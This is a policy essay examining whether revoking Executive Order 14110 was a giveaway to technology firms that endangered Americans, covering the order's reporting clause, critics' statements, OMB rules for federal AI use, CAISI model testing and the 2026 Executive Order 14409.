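# The claim that rescinding Executive Order 14110 was a gift to Big Tech that endangers Americans

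## What the 2023 order required and how it was revoked

On 20 January 2025, hours after returning to office, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's 2023 order on artificial intelligence. In *Trump Revokes Biden’s EO on AI, Increasing Risk to Americans*, the consumer group Public Citizen called the revocation a danger to the public, and its co-president Robert Weissman called it "a giant handout to Trump's new techbro friends".

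Whether the claim is right depends a good deal on what the 2023 order required. An executive order is a written directive from the president. *Executive Orders* (2021), an introduction by Richards for the Congressional Research Service, explains that such an order has legal effect only when the president draws on a power that comes from Article II of the Constitution or from Congress. The president runs the executive branch, so he can easily direct agencies to write reports or guidance. Imposing requirements on private companies is harder because a federal agency can typically issue regulations only where a law passed by Congress authorises them, as the lawyer Bullock notes in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024). To require information from AI developers, Biden therefore had to use a power that Congress had already granted. A later president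 can generally revoke such an order, but the statute it relied on remains in force.

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. According to Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, it directed over 50 federal entities to carry out more than 100 specific actions in eight policy areas, including security, privacy, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. Officials were to do nearly all of this work. In *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sorts it into standalone projects, guidelines, programmes and regulations.

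The order led to some standalone projects that ended once the work was finished. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency inside the Commerce Department, published a generative AI companion to its existing guide on managing AI risks. The order also produced guidelines. The most important came from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and restricted how federal agencies could use AI that affects people's rights or safety. Other work took the form of ongoing programmes, such as the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, in which the National Science Foundation supplies researchers with computing power, data and models. Only the regulations would have bound private firms. One draft, from January 2024, would have required American cloud companies to report whenever a foreign customer tried to train a large model on their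 machines.

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Commerce Department used powers it already had to set up the AI Safety Institute, its body for testing advanced models, so revoking the order did not by itself abolish the institute. The institute launched a day after the order, and people often say the order created it.

### The reporting clause

Section 4.2(a), the reporting clause, matters most for the claim. In it, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose reporting duties on AI developers and on the owners of very large computing clusters (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

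The developers in question were companies building, or showing an intent to build, "potential dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as AI models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), trained on broad data and usable in a wide range of contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order's three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control. Models that met these criteria counted even if they had safeguards against misuse.

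Nobody can measure a model's dangerous abilities before it exists, so the order used computing power as the test. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the clause applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. A computing cluster was covered if its machines were in one data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at that threshold would need about eleven and a half days at full theoretical speed to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of full speed.

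Cluster owners had to report that the cluster existed, where it was, and how much computing power it had. Developers had to report more:

- their current and planned training activities, with the physical and digital security around them;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who steals them can run), and how the company protected them;
- the model's results in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

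Red-team testing is a deliberate attempt to find a system's flaws, such as harmful outputs or openings for misuse. The order required NIST to write guidance for this testing. Until that guidance existed, companies had to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

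The clause applied to tests a company "has conducted" and did not require it to run any, so a company that had run none would have had no results to send. NIST's guidance was likewise meant "to enable" developers to test. One could argue that the clause presupposed testing, and that a large developer would not have liked to tell the government it had done none. That is probably true, but it amounts to pressure rather than a duty to test. Section 4.2 also gave the government no power to delay or forbid a model's release, whatever the results were.

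Many news stories described a stricter requirement. Reuters, in *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025), reported that developers had to share safety-test results "before they were released to the public". The Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), likewise said companies had to share details before their systems "are unleashed to the public". The reporting clause sets no such deadline. Its only wording on timing is "on an ongoing basis", and it does not mention release.

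The stricter version most likely comes from the White House fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its summary of the clause ends with a promise that the measures will make AI systems safe "before companies make them public", which expressed a hope about their effect. The news stories were partly right, since companies had to report planned training and the government would normally have heard of a model well before the public did. But the order's text would have allowed the test results to arrive after the launch.

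Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, for the power to demand all this. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when needed to administer the Act. Presidents had mostly used the section for one-off surveys of particular industries, and critics thought that requiring open-ended reporting from AI companies stretched it too far. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that an emergency statute should not be used this way. Bullock accepted that the use could be called bad policy but found the legal objection weak, because Congress had widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and critical infrastructure, and nothing in the Act limits surveys to a single round. Bullock's argument seems stronger on the Act's wording alone.

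The choice of statute also shaped the clause's purpose. When Commerce justified the reports in the Federal Register (2024), it cited the needs of the defence industry. It argued that military equipment would come to rely on these models, so the government had to know whether they were reliable and secure, and what hostile states or terrorists might do with them. Its argument did not rely on fraud, discrimination or privacy, which take up much of the rest of the 2023 order. So if ending the reports put Americans at risk, it was mainly from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and much less from the everyday harms that consumer groups usually deal with.

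### One survey and an unfinished rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. That October, the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) stated that companies had notified it of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters.

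It is unclear whose models these red-team results covered, because a month earlier the bureau had judged in the Federal Register that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds for models and clusters. The results may have concerned models still in development, or models below the threshold that companies reported anyway, but Commerce did not specify. The Defense Production Act also bars officials from publishing such answers unless the president finds that withholding them would harm the national defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the public knows little about how the exchanges worked in practice. It is on record that companies reported, but not whether their reports ever led the government to do anything about a dangerous model.

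The survey collected information only once, and Commerce wanted regular reports. On 11 September 2024 it published a proposed reporting rule. Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations, was acquiring a large enough cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would send back questions on the topics in the reporting clause and on anything else bearing on safety, reliability or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up. A company that had reported once and then had nothing new would still have to confirm this for seven more quarters. The proposal would also have raised the network speed that defined a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and it left biological models to a separate survey.

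Even this rule would not have tied reports to model releases. A company could have notified the bureau on 15 April, answered its questions in May, finished red-team tests in June and released the model in early July, before the next notification was due on 15 July. Bullock pointed out that, unlike the companies' existing voluntary promises to share safety information, the rule would have been enforceable, with possible civil and criminal penalties, and the government would have chosen the questions.

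The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, but Commerce published no final rule before Biden left office, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, so the quarterly reports never began. The Philadelphia Inquirer's report treats the reporting requirement as still in effect on 20 January 2025. In one sense it was, because the president's instruction to Commerce stood. But when Commerce proposed the rule, the only data collection it described was the January 2024 survey. Trump's revocation therefore mostly removed the mandate for future reports.

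### The orders of January 2025

Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal the 2023 order. In its platform, his campaign accused the order of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. He revoked it with one line in Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked 78 orders and memoranda and contains no argument about AI. The 2023 order is item (ggg), listed between an order on COVID-19 vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The opening statement of purpose concerns diversity programmes, the border and climate policy.

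Revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have done under it, so Section 3(b) of Executive Order 14148 instructed the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, two White House offices, to review all federal actions taken under the revoked orders and to "rescind, replace, or amend" them as appropriate. The section set no deadline for that review, but it set a 45-day deadline for a list of further Biden-era orders to rescind and possible replacements. Section 3(c) also gave the National Security Advisor 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. Biden's memoranda included one on AI, issued in October 2024, that the 2023 order had called for.

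The same day, Trump froze pending regulations across the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation concluded that this paused both of the order's unfinished rules, one for AI developers and one for cloud companies, until the new administration reviewed them.

Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), followed three days later, on 23 January, and dealt only with AI. Its opening states that it "revokes certain existing AI policies", but its operative sections revoke nothing directly. They set up a second review, led by the president's science adviser, the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and the National Security Advisor. These officials were to "immediately" review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and identify anything that might obstruct a new policy to "sustain and enhance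 America's global AI dominance". Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, where the law allowed. If that took time, they were to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

Again Trump set no deadline for finishing the review, but he required an AI action plan within 180 days, by 22 July 2025. He singled out only two documents by number, OMB memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18, and gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March, to revise them as necessary to fit the new policy.

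## The charge that the revocation was a handout that raised risks

In his four-sentence statement on the revocation, Robert Weissman named no provision of the 2023 order. Public Citizen put the danger in the headline, but Weissman wrote mostly about money. He said the "tech libertarian extremists" around Trump wanted to get rid of AI regulation "to boost profits", and that the public would pay for the handout. He added that the order had aimed to make AI safer, but he did not explain which rule had protected whom or how losing it would hurt anyone. The charge could still be right, since press statements rarely contain a full argument, and other critics supplied some of what he left out.

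Alondra Nelson came closest to making both halves of the charge. She had been acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under Biden and helped shape his approach to AI and civil rights, so she was partly defending her own work. In *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*, which the Center for American Progress, a think tank, issued the same day, she called the revocation "payback to Silicon Valley billionaires" that would leave the public unprotected. She cited the loss of developers' openness about their safety testing and of federal standards for cybersecurity and other risks. She also thought people who feel unprotected will not take up AI's benefits.

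Weissman and Nelson both held that good rules help innovation, which makes it harder to see how scrapping them was a gift to the industry. Weissman addressed this by separating innovation from profit, so that a company could earn more while the technology got worse. That is possible, but he gave no example.

Nicole Gill, who runs the campaign group Accountable Tech, credited the order with protecting people from AI fraud, discrimination in housing and criminal justice, and unsafe tools in health care. With the order gone, Gill wrote in *Statement on President Trump’s Repeal of White House Order on AI* (2025), "these protections disappear".

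This was wrong as a description of the law. Biden's order mostly told agencies to study such problems and write guidance, and the guidance stood until somebody withdrew it. Congress wrote the laws against fraud and housing discrimination, and Trump could not repeal them by executive order. The claim was more accurate as a forecast. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation told the Associated Press that agencies froze their work on Biden's AI policies right after the revocation (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025, *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*).

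Gill also wrote that developers of the most powerful models would no longer be "required to test or report" the threats their models pose. The order had required them only to report the results of any tests they ran, not to run any. Gill was right that they would no longer have to report, although the Commerce Department had made companies do so only once.

On 31 January the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) disputed the White House's reason for the repeal. EPIC (2025) argued that there was no evidence that "basic transparency, reporting, and risk acknowledgement" had slowed the spread of AI, and plenty of evidence that AI was already harming people. It said that removing the requirements "with no alternative protections proposed" would make those harms worse.

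The first part of this argument seems weak. The quarterly reports never began, so AI's growth in 2024 is little evidence of what regular reporting would have cost. The White House fact sheet of 23 January, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), claimed that the order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate", but it gave no evidence either. Both the order's defenders and its opponents had a reason to exaggerate how demanding it was.

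EPIC also got the date wrong, though the mistake doesn't affect its argument. It wrote that Trump overturned the 2023 order on 23 January, but he had done so three days earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* correctly attributes the rescission to Executive Order 14148. The White House probably caused the confusion, because its fact sheet said that "today's" order revoked Biden's. But the order Trump signed on 23 January, as printed in the Federal Register, refers to the 2023 order as already "revoked".

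Two lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Akselrod and Venzke, were more restrained, calling Biden's protections "fledgling" and "modest". Their examples were a chief AI officer in each agency, public transparency, and regular tests of whether a tool was accurate and lawful. They also reported that agencies had begun to remove AI guidelines and protections for jobseekers from their websites.

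They described people missing out on jobs because software ranked them below equally qualified applicants, and people having their benefits cut or being flagged for fraud because of erroneous or unfair AI decisions. By their own account, these harms were already happening, so the 2023 order had not stopped them. They claimed that faster adoption with fewer checks would cause more of them, which is plausible but hard to measure.

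On who gains, Akselrod and Venzke pointed to the industry's influence over appointments and to a separate Trump order on federal hiring. They feared that order's call for "modern technology" was code for automated video interviews and chatbots. That may be so, but firms that sell interview software are very different from the few developers who train models above the 2023 order's threshold, so the critics did not all have the same beneficiaries in mind.

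### The letter about veterans and benefits

The most specific argument came from the Consumer Federation of America, Mozilla (the maker of the Firefox browser) and five other groups, including the veterans' organisation Common Defense. On 30 January they wrote to four officials, including David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI. Their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Veterans and Consumer Groups to White House* (2025), named three uses of AI in government: helping the Department of Veterans Affairs decide whose care comes first, screening travellers at airports, and reviewing older people's access to retirement benefits.

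Federal rules at the time required agencies to test high-risk systems like these, keep monitoring them, and tell the public about them. The signers asked the White House to keep those requirements. They anticipated the objection that Biden's AI policy was ideological and answered that testing a system before use is ordinary engineering, as it is with aircraft. They also pointed out that Trump, in an executive order from his first term, had told agencies to test their AI regularly, and said that dropping the requirement would be a "significant flip-flop". They added that spending public money on software that might not work would be wasteful.

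This argument is better than Weissman's because it is specific about who is at risk, which decision could go wrong and which rule guards against it. But it is not really about the revocation, because the rules in question were the OMB memoranda, which stayed in force after 20 January. On 23 January Trump ordered OMB to revise them, and the signers were trying to influence that revision.

The signers also overstated their case a little. They wrote that without such guardrails veterans and older people "will have their benefits improperly altered", but gave no example of a federal system that had done this, or of a test that had prevented it. The accompanying press release, the Consumer Federation of America's *Veterans & Consumer Groups Warn White House Against Reckless AI Rollback* (2025), warned only that the new order "could allow" agencies to use untested AI. That was more accurate, since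 nobody yet knew what OMB would change. The signers did not claim that technology companies would profit, so the letter supports only the part of the charge about danger.

A coalition led by the ACLU (2025) made a similar appeal on 6 March. The White House (2025) released the revised memoranda in April, and the fears came true only in part. According to the ACLU, agencies still had to monitor high-impact systems, maintain human oversight and offer appeals. They no longer had to expressly notify people when an AI system had made a decision against them.

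### The case these critics make together

Together, the critics' statements can support a better argument than any of them made alone. Nelson and Gill supply the part about dangerous models. A developer knows long before anyone else what its new model can do. The reporting clause gave the government a basis for demanding that information even if the developer didn't want to share it. Without the clause, officials may learn that a model could help someone make a biological weapon only if the company decides to tell them.

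The part of the charge about everyday decisions comes from the letter and the ACLU. A veteran can take her claim only to the Department of Veterans Affairs, and she cannot inspect the software that ranks it. She depends on the agency to test the software and disclose its use. Trump had ordered a review of the rules that required this, with instructions to remove obstacles to "AI dominance".

Both losses are more serious because, as EPIC pointed out, the administration had offered no substitute safeguards. A new president may well have better ideas than the old one, but in January 2025 there was only a plan due in six months. For at least that long, the public had less protection and got nothing in exchange.

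Whether the revocation endangered people doesn't depend on why Trump acted. It could have done so even if he didn't mean to please his supporters in the industry, and it could have been a favour to them without making anyone less safe. The critics tended to argue as though showing that his motive was bad would also show that the revocation did harm.

The argument about dangerous models is incomplete, however. The government could not have used the reporting clause to block a release, so the reports would have protected people only if officials had acted on them in some other way, such as by preparing defences or pressing the company to delay. It is reasonable to expect that of a government that knows about a threat, but none of the critics explained how it would work. The point about replacements also predates Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026. The Congressional Research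 Service notes that some of its tasks resemble tasks in the 2023 order.

The critics passed over some of the order's most concrete safety measures. Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) required agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a screening framework, which would make it harder to order the ingredients of a dangerous pathogen. It also directed officials to take steps towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Either measure would have supported a headline about risk to Americans better than anything in Weissman's text.

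### What the first news reports said had ended

The first news reports included very little of this criticism. Reuters quoted no advocacy group. It reported that Trump had revoked an order that required developers to share safety-test results and agencies to set standards for the tests and address chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks.

In Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025), published on the evening of 20 January, Washington time, Davalos and Seddiq wrote that the revocation "immediately halts the implementation of key safety and transparency requirements" for developers. This made the change sound more abrupt than it was, since regular reporting by developers had never started.

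The Washington Times (2025) led the next day with praise from industry and from Trump's supporters. It quoted Bob Gourley, a former technology chief at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who wrote that the solution to AI's problems was mostly faster innovation.

The Associated Press did quote a critic. Its report for The Philadelphia Inquirer included both Nelson's complaint that Trump had no "thoughtful replacement" and the view that most of the order's work was complete. O'Brien and Parvini quoted her again after the order of 23 January. She said Americans would know in 60 days whether there would be a level playing field for every developer "or just the tech billionaires". Three days earlier she had called the revocation payback, but she now treated the question of who would benefit as open, at least until OMB had revised its memoranda.

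Weissman's statement seems to have had little pickup. None of these reports quotes it.

The coalition's letter did better, because CNBC covered it on the day it came out. The story, as carried by NBC Washington (2025), covered the signers' views at length but misstated their main point. CNBC reported that they had described the revoked order's safety rules as applying to "large enterprises that built AI systems", but they had written about federal agencies and contractors that deploy such systems. A reader could easily have concluded that the letter was about regulating technology companies.

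### How "handout" became "gift"

In January 2025, Weissman called the revocation a "handout" and Nelson called it "payback". These groups didn't use the phrase "gift to Big Tech" until six months later, when they applied it to something other than the revocation.

On 23 July 2025 the administration released the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered in January. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, called the plan "yet another gift to Big Tech" in *Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025). Beller, Branch and colleagues at Public Citizen likewise called that month's AI announcements "a gift to Big Tech" in *Trump Administration’s Reckless AI Agenda*. Butler's "yet another" implies earlier gifts, and he may have counted the revocation among them, but he did not list any.

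"Gift" describes the plan better than the revocation. According to EPIC, the plan directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding on AI-related funding, and directed the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to set aside Biden-era enforcement actions that "unduly burden AI innovation". A company under one of those actions would have had something definite to gain. Consumer groups used the phrase "a gift to Big Tech" about the plan, not the revocation, though applying it to the revocation still reflects their general view.

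Public Citizen itself conflated the two acts. Its press release *Trump’s AI Action Plan Serves Big Tech, Not the American People* stated that the plan "revokes the Biden-era AI Executive Order", but the order had already been revoked.

Critics later used the same language about the administration's campaign against state AI laws. In November 2025, The Tech Oversight Project (2025) called a draft order on the subject "Another Big Tech Handout". When Trump announced the final order in December, Weissman called it a "reward to Big Tech" in Public Citizen's *Trump Grants His Greedy Big Tech Buddies’ Christmas Wish*. This time a news outlet, the progressive site Common Dreams, quoted his statement at length.

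## Whether little was left to revoke, and what the public lost

The usual reply to critics like Weissman was that the 2023 order had already served its purpose. The Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer called the repeal "a symbolic mark" on the future of AI. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told the AP that "the executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded". She meant the studies agencies had written under the order, which companies and state governments could still use.

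Several policy analysts agreed. The Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, judged in *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* that the repeal "had little substantive impact", because agencies had essentially finished their tasks. Americans for Responsible Innovation called the immediate impact "limited". Before the inauguration, the news site Axios forecast that the repeal could be "more of a rebrand", since agencies had already met more than 100 deadlines and the order mostly left private companies alone.

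Several of these people liked the order's aims. Americans for Responsible Innovation had helped lead a coalition supporting the AI Safety Institute, and the Council on Foreign Relations wanted the institute strengthened. Givens stressed that Biden had built on themes from Trump's first term. They had no obvious motive to excuse the revocation, but they wanted the work to last, which may have made them a little too ready to describe it as finished and uncontroversial.

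Givens was right about the studies, but the order had other parts, and not all of its work was finished. Axios listed tasks due after Trump took office, including at least four new AI research institutes by April 2025 and OMB guidance on labelling and authenticating government AI by June. MacKenzie wrote in *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*, a press release for Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the repeal also ended developers' duty to share safety-test results.

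### What ended, what stalled and what survived

The published studies and guides survived best. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that they would probably stay in place unless agencies tried to replace them. The National AI Research Resource pilot was less secure. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected existing projects to run until the pilot's planned end in January 2026, but thought the pilot might not accept new ones.

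The clearest loss is the reporting clause, which ended on 20 January 2025, although Commerce had used it for only one survey. Trump or a later president could still use the Defense Production Act to order another.

The two unfinished rules, one for developers and one for cloud companies, stalled. The cloud rule would also have required companies to identify their foreign customers, so officials could have noticed a hostile group renting computing power it could not buy. Commerce had still not finished the rule after a year, so when Trump froze it, the public lost the prospect of a safeguard.

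### The rules for the government's own AI

The Council on Foreign Relations expected the practical effect of the rescission to depend on what happened to the OMB memoranda. The old memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, set minimum practices for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" systems. It also listed uses that agencies had to presume belonged to one category or the other.

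In April 2025 OMB replaced it with memorandum M-25-21, which has a single category, "high-impact AI". A system belongs there if an agency relies mainly on its output for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a law firm's summary, agencies must:

- test the system before using it;
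- assess its impact before and during use;
- keep adequate human oversight;
- offer a remedy or appeal to people affected by its decisions;
- stop or pause any system that does not comply.

Much of this carried over from the Biden memorandum. In IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, one expert, Hirsch, found "more overlap than I expected" but also saw "important things left out". The ACLU noted one omission, the duty to tell people expressly when an AI system had made a decision against them. *White House Issues Guidance on Use and Procurement of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, lists effects on the climate and environment as also omitted. The missing notice would probably matter more than the climate omission to a veteran wrongly ranked by software, since it is hard to appeal against a decision without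 knowing that a machine made it.

Agencies can also grant waivers, but they must report them to OMB and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Agencies now have to build more of their own oversight, and the Federation of American Scientists warned that poorly funded ones may not manage it, including some whose tools most affect people on low incomes.

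OMB gave agencies 365 days to document their compliance, so the deadline fell on 3 April 2026, over fourteen months after the revocation. The trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their compliance. Some had met the requirements, others were still working on them, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline altogether. Some had reclassified systems, which may have corrected honest mistakes but is also an easy way to avoid the tests.

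The veterans' and consumer groups that had asked the White House to keep testing and monitoring therefore got most of what they wanted, at least on paper, but compliance has been uneven.

### The institute that tests models

The summary line above *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) described the revocation as reversing the creation of "infrastructure for testing frontier AI models". The main piece of that infrastructure, the AI Safety Institute, survived because it rested on the Commerce Department's own authority. Trump's order of 23 January did not mention it. In 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

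The institute's work with companies survived too. Under Biden, NIST had signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In early May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. NIST later took down its announcement without explanation, according to the trade site CIO Dive. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted that officials were not blocking any releases.

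These agreements are arguably a better way to find dangerous abilities than the reporting clause. The clause would have given officials only the results of whatever tests a company had chosen to run, while CAISI can test the model itself. But a company can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic left out other leading developers and gave the public no information about the results.

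### Claude Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding software flaws, and gave access only to a small group of partners. Such a model can help defenders patch weaknesses or help attackers break in. CIO Dive reported that Mythos "upended the White House's calculus on AI". On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, after abandoning a draft in May that would have allowed reviews of up to 90 days.

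*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, directed officials to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. If a model passes a threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) can designate it a "covered frontier model". Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

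It also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the discovery and patching of software flaws. Trump had brought back federal scrutiny of advanced models, but in a very different form:

| | Reporting clause, 2023 | Executive Order 14409, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, until Commerce set another test | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability |
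| What officials receive | Training plans, security measures and the company's red-team results | Access to the model itself |
| Dangers | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and others | Cyberattacks |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis", including planned training | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The orders' obligations differ partly for legal reasons. Biden had cited a statute that let him compel developers. Just Security, a law and policy site, noted that Trump cited none, so he could not lawfully have imposed a licence through this order.

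The old clause would have at least partly covered some of the gaps that experts found in the new order. The researcher Theo Bearman warned that a focus on cyber ability could leave the government unaware of other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, which the old clause called for information on. His warning appears in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a set of reactions from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, collected by Rosen and O’Brien.

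O'Brien worried about powerful models that companies use internally and never release. The clause applied to training, so a developer would have had to report such a model if it passed the threshold. Bearman also thought 30 days might be too short, because outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

The Congressional Research Service also sees possible gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. It describes a shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, towards AI security, or protection from threats such as cyberattacks. But developers who do take part may face closer questions about their training data and red-team results than before, and officials could end up asking for much of what Biden's clause had required.

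Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called the order a "course correction" that could not undo "the years wasted on dismantling some of the most vital pillars" of the country's cybersecurity response. Reversals often look this way to the other party, but CIO Dive made much the same observation, that Trump had scrapped a requirement to share safety tests and was now asking for early access to models. Warner's complaint seems to have been about more than the 2023 order. Another critic in the same article blamed cuts to the government's cybersecurity agencies, which the revocation did not cause.

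### How voluntary the new system is

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the controls forced both models out of public access, for Americans as well. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government then worked with Anthropic on stronger security before the models became available again.

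On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It released the model widely on 9 July, after officials had agreed. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the White House had begun deciding which organisations got the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve private companies' releases.

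People with different politics have concluded that the system is voluntary mostly in name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it "de facto involuntary" licensing. The Center for American Progress, which had published Nelson's condemnation of the revocation, later described the two main sets of rules in Biden's order as "small in comparison" with what Trump had built.

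This complicates the claim that revoking the order left the public exposed. By the summer of 2026 the government had shown that it could take a model off the market, which the reporting clause never allowed. It did so with export controls, which Trump's revocation had not affected. The episode is weaker evidence that the public was safer, because an improvised intervention depends on officials noticing the danger and choosing to act. A standing duty to report would at least have given them information regularly.

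The framework was meant to make this more orderly. The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but an official said "we are [not] going to broadcast" unclassified documents to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people briefed on it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and officials from several offices would take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release.

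If these accounts are right, the framework is narrower than the reporting clause, which did not exempt open models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who still expected the framework to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. It also quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which argued that a rulebook to protect the public cannot work if only technology companies know what is in it. Both complaints could be justified, since secret rules can burden companies and still fail to protect the public.

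*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the White House in September to publish the framework. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders could not establish. So it is hard to judge what the framework has achieved since August. The known government reviews of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models all came before it.

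On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed another voluntary agreement with Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, independent outside audits, and oversight by a board committee. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord created no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The outside audits go beyond what the reporting clause required, but the government cannot penalise a company for breaking the accord, whereas it could have penalised violations of the proposed reporting rule.

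### Whether the revocation harmed anyone

The loss of a mandatory source of information is well documented, but none of these critics, analysts or reporters identifies a person or organisation harmed because Trump revoked the 2023 order.

Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser on technology, came closest to a causal argument. In remarks to Politico that PYMNTS repeated, he said that because officials had been dismissive of the risks, there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", and the government was now improvising. This is a plausible criticism of the administration's attitude, but Khan did not blame the revocation itself, and CAISI had kept testing models throughout.

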